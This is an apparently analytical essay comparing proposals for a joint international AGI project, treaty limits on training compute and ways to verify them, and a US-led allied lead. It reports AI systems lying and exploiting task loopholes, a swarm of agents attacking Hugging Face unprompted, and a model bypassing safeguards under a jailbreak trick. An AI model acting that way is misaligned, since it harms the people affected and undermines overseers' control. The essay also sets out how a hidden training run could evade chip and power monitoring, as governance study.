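CERN's budget is a poor guide to what a joint AGI project would cost. CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The four companies covered in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) planned to invest several hundred times that much in a single year. Much of the computing capacity they are buying serves customers rather than training frontier models, but even a tenth of the investment would far exceed CERN's budget.

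The European plan is larger than CERN but small compared with what the companies spend. Reddel and Pataki estimated that the institution would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 chips to compete with leading developers by 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues put the total cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The four companies would spend that total in roughly three weeks. The EU's existing AI Factories programme caps its investment in computing at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 of the same chips.

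Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers can compete without matching American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier on much smaller budgets, and a partnership could concentrate on promising methods that others neglect. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as potential recruits. That number includes everyone who came from a country other than the US or China, even if they now work for an American company, so it doesn't show how many would join. Following the frontier on a small budget is also easier than leading it. DeepSeek's example suggests that a partnership could build a useful model, but a project that trails its rivals has no lead to give it time for safety work.

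The designers also disagree about future costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will grow 2.4-fold each year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They warn that their sources consider such figures unreliable, and that Amodei expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026, when their own projection gives just over $1 billion. At the same growth rate, the cost would reach about $38 billion in 2030, whereas MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A coalition of middle powers might keep up for a while at $38 billion, but even the US would struggle to pay $1 trillion for a run, which is part of why MacAskill wants to start soon.

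European governments have agreed to something much smaller. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports plans for a European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with initial funding of over €1 billion that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. That sum is around 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary. Hardware is due to get more money. The Commission has invited bids for up to seven large data centres, or "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of EU and national funding, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Businesses and universities would share these centres, so they would not amount to one concentrated effort.

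Some Europeans want to go much further. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a strategy whose backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager. It calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share at about 5% in 2025, so that share would have to triple while the world's capacity kept growing. The strategy is mostly about Europe's strength and security. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) lists the distribution of gains from AI and AI's effect on the environment among the important questions it leaves out.

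### The missing plan

When a student asked Brundage after his lecture why a CERN for AI was controversial, he answered that it might go against some parties' interests. He later decided that his answer was wrong and that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fitted the incentives of companies and countries. In his words, the idea has a low "policy readiness level".

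He suggested that one company might start by committing 1% of its computing power. A second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%, so that nobody took a large risk at any one time. Participants could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. He left open how the project would sell what it made and what to do about military uses, and he suspected that companies would need special permission under competition law to cooperate so closely.

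Later designers have filled in some of this. Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned a legal comparison, which favoured a Joint Undertaking, an existing type of EU body that lets public and private partners run research together. MacAskill has drafted a treaty. Abecassis and colleagues mainly argue for a project and leave its founders to decide on membership, voting and the release of models.

The weak point of the plan is whether the US would have enough incentive to join. MacAskill thinks it might do so to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could put pressure on it, for example by withholding the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today. They would be more plausible if American leaders believed that AI was about to improve itself very quickly, but he thinks the leaders probably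 won't believe this. So he offers his plan mainly for a crisis that suddenly changes what is politically possible.

Brundage's first answer may deserve more credit than he gave it. More detailed plans now exist, but governments have provided a small fraction of the money they require. This suggests that a good plan is not enough, though it doesn't prove that he was wrong about the plans, because large institutions take years to form.

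### Theft and delay

A joint project would bring together the most valuable model weights in the world and give people from many countries some access to them. If someone stole the weights, a careless project could benefit from the joint project's work. Brundage would therefore secure the project before it pools anything important. He wants it to meet the highest of the security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and to have friendly experts regularly try to break in. He would also divide technical secrets among the staff so that one defector couldn't reveal everything. The European plan keeps sensitive research in a central facility with its own teams and spreads the rest among partners.

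MacAskill also has to guard against theft by a member, because half of the project's computers would be in the US, which could seize them once AGI existed. He would give every founder's leadership access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, he would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This would keep a stored copy fairly safe, but a model in use is harder to protect. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run it, and Brundage reports that the protected areas of today's chips are too small for a full-sized model. A government that seized a working data centre might therefore get the decrypted weights before anyone used a kill switch.

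Brundage admits that the project might become a large, ineffective bureaucracy. The proposed designs deal with this by limiting what member states can decide. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet. They would give individual programme directors wide freedom after a three-month trial in which the directors defend their plans to experts. MacAskill would leave ordinary decisions to the US so that the project could move quickly. Both designs give members less of the say that was supposed to attract them.

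Getting started may be slower than making decisions. The EU first announced the gigafactories in February 2025. According to ITPro, applications are due by November 2026, decisions are expected by early 2027, and construction is planned to begin later that year. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five of these centres having 100,000 chips each by 2027. More than 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office thought the next one or two years would probably be decisive for Europe, according to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026). Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) attributes a similar estimate to an EU envoy. The programmes in the European plan would each last five to seven years, so if the experts are right, an institution that began now would finish its first round of research well after the decisive period.

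### Who would control it

Concentrating AI in one project could also concentrate power. Forethought thinks that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen it. A monopoly would also have no competitors to limit the effects of its bad decisions.

Brundage replies that a group can control AI without running the place where it is built. Electricity companies, for example, are often monopolies, but governments still set rules about whom they have to serve. He suggests asking the public how much risk to accept, requiring wide agreement for the most important choices, and leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in a rival project. MacAskill argues that in a coalition of democracies, each leader would fear losing power to the others and so would demand safeguards that the US might not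 impose on itself if it acted alone.

This is a reasonable argument for including more countries, but it works only if they can refuse something. They can under MacAskill's full rule, but might not be able to under his draft treaty. He also acknowledges that his founding group of nine countries, which have less than a tenth of the world's population, is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. He accepts this because he thinks the alternative is one country making all the decisions. People outside the nine might reasonably answer that an agreement among nine rich countries is only a small improvement.

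### One more racer

If the US and China do not join, a joint project adds a competitor, which by Bostrom's reasoning makes the race more dangerous. This objection applies to both the Oxford and European designs.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that their partnership would have less reason to hurry because it wouldn't have to satisfy shareholders every quarter. They believe existing developers neglect the reliability that hospitals and governments want, and that the partnership could concentrate on it. They also hope it would attract researchers who dislike how companies work, and that companies would then have to behave better to keep their staff. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with strong AI could make a race less dangerous, since falling behind a rival would matter less to states that had access to the coalition's technology.

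These replies would be more convincing if the project's backers didn't also promise to win back economic and military ground. A government that has spent tens of billions of euros to escape dependence on foreign AI will not want to hear that its own model is late. OpenAI also began as a non-profit with a mission that was supposed to free it from commercial pressure.

MacAskill tries to solve the problem by stopping competing developers. Members would need permission to train large models outside the project, and non-members would lose the benefits offered to them if they kept competing. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead to pause later. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If the agreement then collapsed, AI progress would have accelerated without the planned pause.

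Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could be useful even if it did not lead the field, because it would train researchers, build infrastructure and give its members more influence in negotiations. But they concede that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from the dependence that worries them most. MacAskill lists a rival programme among the threats that could push the US into a joint project. Middle powers could build their own AI and threaten to cut corners or sell the weights to China. This threat would work only if their AI were nearly as good as America's, and by then they would have joined the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

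## The case for agreeing limits first, and how they would be checked

MacAskill's plan would set up a joint project and ban other large training runs. People who put limits first want only the ban, at least initially. They argue that nobody can steer AGI toward curing disease or reducing poverty while several developers are racing to build it, because a developer that pauses to choose goals for its system, or to check that the system will follow them, will be overtaken by a rival that doesn't.

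### Why limits would come first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their case on how developers make AI. Developers don't write a model's goals line by line, as they would in an ordinary program, and researchers can't yet tell from its weights what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Users can still trick today's models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent, and some models lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder versions of these problems in a system smarter than people. If such a system pursued aims of its own, its makers could not count on it to cure diseases as they had hoped.

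They don't claim to know this will happen. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They think a 10% chance justifies stopping, provided everyone stops. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

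Companies under heavy competition still build useful things, so a race doesn't make it impossible to direct AGI toward society's problems. But a developer in a race can't easily decide to wait, and waiting may be the most important choice if nobody knows how to control the next system. Hassabis's remark at Davos that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees supports this point about waiting.

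Some advocates of limits regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They think the version governments might actually fund, a new laboratory that trails the leading companies, would do little for safety. A version that helped would require those companies to stop and merge, which would be far harder than creating an inspection agency. In their view, the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They therefore want states to agree now on what nobody may build, then set up a body to check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

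Europe's small budgets for a joint laboratory are consistent with the first half of this argument. The second half is less convincing, because a government that will not pay for a shared laboratory may be no more willing to admit inspectors. Limits could also come first and a joint project later. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift their limits once a cautious, globally monitored AI project exists.

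### What states would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement, a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under a more detailed proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, which could admit other powerful states later.

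The main limit is on training compute. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict enough to cover the larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI gave away in 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Scher and colleagues' figures. Nobody could lawfully train another model like it, though people could keep using the existing one.

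Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set numerical thresholds, with bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The thresholds vary this much because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, which is also why Scher and colleagues chose a low number.

Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small laboratories could keep their machines without posing much of a threat.

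Scher and colleagues also propose a second, more unusual limit, on research. They would ban research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines the treaty's checks, with exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A cap on compute alone would become weaker every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that the transformer design behind today's language models alone equalled about two years of such progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so treaty members could monitor compliance partly by interviewing them.

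The treaty would mostly not restrict deployment. People could keep using existing models, because the treaty aims to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. If a dangerous system already existed, states would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive checks. Other agreements could target deployment directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before releasing it widely.

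If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with export controls and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues don't specify these means, which presumably include sabotage and perhaps military force.

### How the limits would end

Most proposals say much more about starting a pause than about ending one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the main treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies how members would know it had achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

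Finke's subject is what he calls relaxation conditions. When members meet one, they raise the compute limit a step, and a high enough limit amounts to ending the agreement. He judges each condition by four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** Whether it tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** Whether a state that changes its mind has a legitimate way out. A state without one may simply cheat.
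- **Verifiability.** Whether everyone can agree that members have met it.
- **Precedent.** Whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

He lists them here in order of importance, on the assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His ratings of the main options are:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
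|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

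"Preparedness" covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only option with high accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. One candidate would require a capable model that produces nothing harmful when skilled, well-paid testers attack it. Finke describes a system that no single tester defeated on all ten test cases during about 3,000 hours of such testing. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

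A global project seems a poor way to end the limits. Even with more time for safety work, its members would have to work out when it was safe to continue. The project would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful compared with any of its member states, so Finke doubts that governments would want to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. Advocates of a joint project who accept a pause first should probably not make the project the only way to end the pause.

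Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and members would vote on them. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long.

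The agreement is weakest if members can't agree on conditions after five years. They may then extend it by two years or end it, but an extension also needs their agreement, so a state that wanted to resume development could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Companies that expected this could prepare for the end date, a problem Finke himself raises with fixed time limits.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

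A state that stops while its rival secretly continues is worse off than if neither had stopped, so an agreement depends heavily on verification. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, uses the term broadly to cover independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. To verify a limit on training, inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are and what they are used for.

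Checks would start with a register of advanced AI chips. Very few companies can make these chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it through packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused inspection, other countries could withhold the equipment it needs.

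Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but that around a million would still be missing. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, although it searched only for large sites.

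Next, each state would declare its data centres and let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and make short-notice visits to suspicious buildings. If they couldn't establish what a group of chips was being used for, they could require the owner to switch the chips off, and could then check that they stayed off. None of this needs new technology, but it does need governments that are willing to admit inspectors.

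Satellite images and electricity records help to find undeclared data centres. A data centre that draws 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, usually has noticeably more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1 MW the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole installation fits in a shipping container. Electricity records have a similar problem, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do.

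These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A data centre full of registered chips can still break the rules. Its owner might say that it is answering customers' questions while it trains a new model. Inspectors could watch every computation, but no company or army would allow that. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this:

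1. While the chips run, trusted hardware computes a short fingerprint of their code and data. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, and nobody can feasibly produce different data that match it.
2. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
3. Later, the owner takes the original code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. The fingerprint proves that the owner hasn't swapped them.
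4. Computers there check the material against the rules, for example by repeating part of the work. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Inspectors would also have to compare the total declared work with what the site's chips could have done in that time, because the owner may have left something out.

Security features inside the chips could produce the fingerprints, and some of the newest chips already have such features. Adding new ones would take several years, and it would be hard to prove to a rival that they contained nothing hidden. Devices outside the chips look quicker to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would record all traffic in and out of a data centre, but the design is only schematic.

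Inspectors could also use sensors that measure electricity, though two recent experiments had mixed results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded the pattern of current while the chip did permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the pattern changed. It caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the owner secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the permitted pattern, the program could miss later cheating with no sign that it had failed. The test also involved a small model and an owner who didn't adapt to the detector.

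Measuring how much computation took place is harder. The energy that a meter records is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus overheads such as cooling. The owner can change the energy per operation, for instance by changing the number format or voltage. An owner who cheats can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from measurements that, in the worst case, a power reading alone can't rule out a hidden workload as large as the machine's entire normal capacity. If inspectors can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and measure the energy it needs, they can reduce the workload that could go undetected to a small fraction of that capacity.

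People may notice a secret project that instruments miss. The engineers, electricians and suppliers who work on it have to know something about it, and an agreement could give them a protected way to report it. Inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies would keep gathering information as they do now. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Someone who exposes their own government's secret project may also need refuge abroad, which a domestic whistleblower law can't provide.

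The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can reveal | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that go missing | Feasible, but states would have to set it up |
| Inspectors and cameras | Undeclared chips at known sites | Usable where a state grants access |
| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | In use, but unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Usable if power companies cooperate |
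| Security features in chips | Which code and data ran | On sale, but not designed to withstand great powers |
| Network recorders | Work that differs from the declaration | Designs and pilots |
| Current and power sensors | Undeclared work on known chips | Laboratory tests |
| Repeating declared work | False declarations | Pilots |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Whatever the staff know | Usable, with uncertain results |

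Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) called research on AI verification nascent. Engineers have since started to build verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which records network traffic and repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. These are companies' accounts of their own work, and Amodo's pilot covers only one rack, far less hardware than a national system would have to cover.

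Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They thought states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because the members of a shared institution can see how it uses them. This favours a joint project. However, members who can see inside the shared laboratory still can't tell whether one of them is running a second laboratory in secret, so a project that depends on having no rivals would also need a way to verify what data centres compute.

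### A hidden training run in numbers

Suppose a government wants to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which the United States once required developers to report their training runs. It allows 90 days for the run, or about 7.8 million seconds, so its chips must perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, might average 40% of its peak, so the government needs about 32,000 of them. At 1.4 kW each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw 45 MW.

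A site that size is well above the 10 MW at which satellites become reliable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, though, the same capability soon needs a much smaller one:

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
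| After four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 MW |

The site drops below 10 MW after about 16 months. A few months into the fifth year, the run needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, it would then need approval instead of being banned.

Even without better algorithms, a government could spread today's run over a year instead of 90 days, using about 7,900 chips and 11 MW. It could also divide the 90-day run among five sites of 9 MW each. Training across several sites has drawbacks, but Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that these will be small.

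Satellites can rule out only careless violations, so inspectors would have to rely more on the chip register, because even a well-hidden building would need 3,600 unregistered chips. The register works for new chips, but about a million existing chips might remain untraced, and 3,600 is less than half a percent of those. An agreement would therefore start with a gap that only informants or intelligence agencies could close before the chips wore out or became obsolete.

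The table also shows why the ban covers research. The threefold yearly improvement is the pace of a whole field in which many people publish what they find. If the ban worked, a cheater would have to discover the improvements alone, and the numbers in the table would fall much more slowly. Limits and open research conflict most directly here, because every published improvement in training makes a secret run smaller and harder to find. Sharing safety techniques or medical data has much less of this effect, or none.

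### Cheating, lost benefits and secrets

Critics can use this example to argue that a pause would penalize only those who comply. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can predict how well their checks would work, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement. They propose combining many methods. Baker and colleagues similarly describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. This is a good answer for large projects, but the methods are less independent than they look when a project is small, because a smaller site is harder to detect from satellite images and electricity records and also has fewer people who could report it.

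A violation matters less if the cheater gains little from it. A secret model slightly better than the public ones would breach trust but might not change the balance of power. Scher and colleagues have little reason to find this reassuring, since they think nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one.

A pause would delay AGI's benefits, which is a more serious drawback for anyone who wants AGI to cure diseases. Bostrom's argument about people alive today implies that each year of delay could mean many more deaths if the cures are real. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up useful capabilities. They reply that people would keep today's AI and could still develop specialised systems, so successors to AlphaFold would probably be allowed. Projects like the Ugandan language models could continue to adapt existing open models, but no company could give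 them a much better one to start from. Whether this loss is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

The pause might also never end. Scher and colleagues expect that it could last decades, and they suggest lifting it only after alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) has succeeded for several years and experts agree that its methods work. Some experts may never agree, and officials who run a system of controls seldom argue for abolishing it. Finke's five-year term addresses this risk, but the limits could then lapse before anyone has solved the alignment problem. I don't see how a treaty could avoid both risks, so negotiators would have to decide which is worse.

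Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Finally, inspection could expose secrets. A rival's inspectors might steal model weights or learn about military systems. Harack (2026) replies in *AI Verification* that software can do much of the inspecting. Both sides read the program before it runs on the private data, and only the result comes out. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The method also protects inspectors, who may not want to reveal a test that contains knowledge about biological weapons.

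Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models. He would not trust current technology with state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out a country with the skills of the United States or China. His 2025 report therefore relies on a neutral data centre, which both sides would guard and either might reserve the right to wipe. If software couldn't resolve a dispute, human assessors could examine the secret material and then live apart from most of society until what they knew was less sensitive. Harack and colleagues think building a neutral data centre could begin now, but its security problems have no publicly known solution. The centre would also be a joint international project, which rival states would have to trust before they could trust each other.

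## The case for keeping a national or allied lead

People who favour a national or allied lead doubt that rival states will build enough trust to cooperate in time. They want one country or alliance to stay so far ahead that its safety doesn't depend on a rival's promises. Such a lead would help people with malaria only indirectly. Supporters expect democracies to use advanced AI more carefully and share it more widely than the Chinese government would, but only if democracies get it first.

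### What a lead offers

A government could sign a treaty and then cheat with chips that inspectors never traced. A state with a long lead faces less risk from this, because it may still have the better model after a rival cheats.

Rivals can also steal a leader's technology. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), accuses Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means asking someone else's model huge numbers of questions and training your own model on the answers. Outsiders can do this, but partners in a joint project would have much better opportunities to steal.

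A lead also allows time for testing and regulation. Anthropic applies Bostrom's reasoning about close rivals to countries, arguing that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to skip tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse, though, and don't show whether Chinese developers would be worse at keeping control of a very powerful system.

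A country or alliance with a lead in AI can attach conditions to what it shares. A country that can't build frontier AI might accept inspections in return for access, as many countries accepted reactor inspections in return for nuclear technology. A leader that gave everything away at the start would lose this bargaining power.

### Four institutions that depend on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out a detailed plan along these lines. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed four institutions that would support each other:

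| Institution | What it would do | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require notice, and later perhaps approval, before the largest training runs and releases | Nuclear plant safety rules |
| International AI Agency | Check that national rules meet a common standard, and promote research and benefit sharing | IAEA |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to states that the agency hasn't certified | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
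| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models for its members | F-35 fighter programme |

Access to chips is the incentive in all four. A company that rejected regulation could not buy enough of the best chips for a frontier training run, and a state that rejected the agency's standards could not import them. Scher and colleagues would stop almost everyone, including the United States, from training frontier models. Belfield wants training to continue under supervision and eventually take place mostly inside the alliance.

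Members would register each advanced chip and audit its owners at random. Later chips might help prove their location. A trusted computer would send the chip a puzzle and time the reply, which would arrive too late if someone had smuggled the chip to a more distant country. The delay is harder to fake than a GPS reading.

Belfield thinks the plan is realistic because so few companies make the equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of item that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 suppliers. But he assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train models across many sites. The assumption is a serious weakness because algorithms have been improving quickly.

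### Why the F-35 and not CERN

Belfield calls a joint AI project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He accepts part of the comparison with CERN, because particle accelerators became too expensive for a single university or small country, and he expects the largest AI data centres to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. But CERN does basic science with little military use, so scientists from rival states can work there together. Frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset, and a Chinese partner would have many chances to steal it.

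He prefers the example of the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor and money from Britain, Canada, Australia and other allies. Partners fall into three tiers based on how much they pay, and a country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets the aircraft.

An AI project on this model would keep its computers in the United States, under American security. Belfield expects that Washington would make the final decisions after consulting its allies and the companies, who could object or leave. Private developers could join over time. The project wouldn't ban their frontier training runs, but it would get the newest chips first and hand down its older ones. Licensed companies or public agencies in member countries could run the finished models, like power stations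 that receive fuel from a central uranium enrichment plant.

Belfield ranks this project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate. He also mentions that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget, which is a worrying precedent for a project that depends on staying ahead.

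### Amodei, Trump and Beijing

Supporters of a national or allied lead disagree about how to use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to use part of the lead for safety work. He has personal reasons to want fast progress, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But two developments convinced him in 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

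He proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent they can verify one.

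Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). To protect that lead, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against theft and distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In a second essay on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

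In September, President Trump opposed calls to slow down AI, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His administration's strategy for winning has been to let American companies sell some powerful chips abroad while holding back the most advanced ones. Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), a Newsmax opinion column, quotes his remark but defends the sales. It argues that American chipmakers need large foreign sales to pay for their next generation of products, and that refusing to sell pushes China to develop its own.

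In a 2017 plan, well before the main American chip controls, the Chinese government set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". From Beijing's perspective, each new restriction strengthens the case for self-reliance, because it confirms that a foreign supplier can cut China off. Abecassis and colleagues make much the same argument for middle powers building their own AI.

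Chinese companies seem less willing to wait for domestic chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

### How chip controls are meant to hold the lead

Chip controls are meant to keep China's best researchers short of compute. Researchers need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to grow over time, especially once AI models do much of the research. Controls on chipmaking equipment serve the same purpose, because China can't make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign machines.

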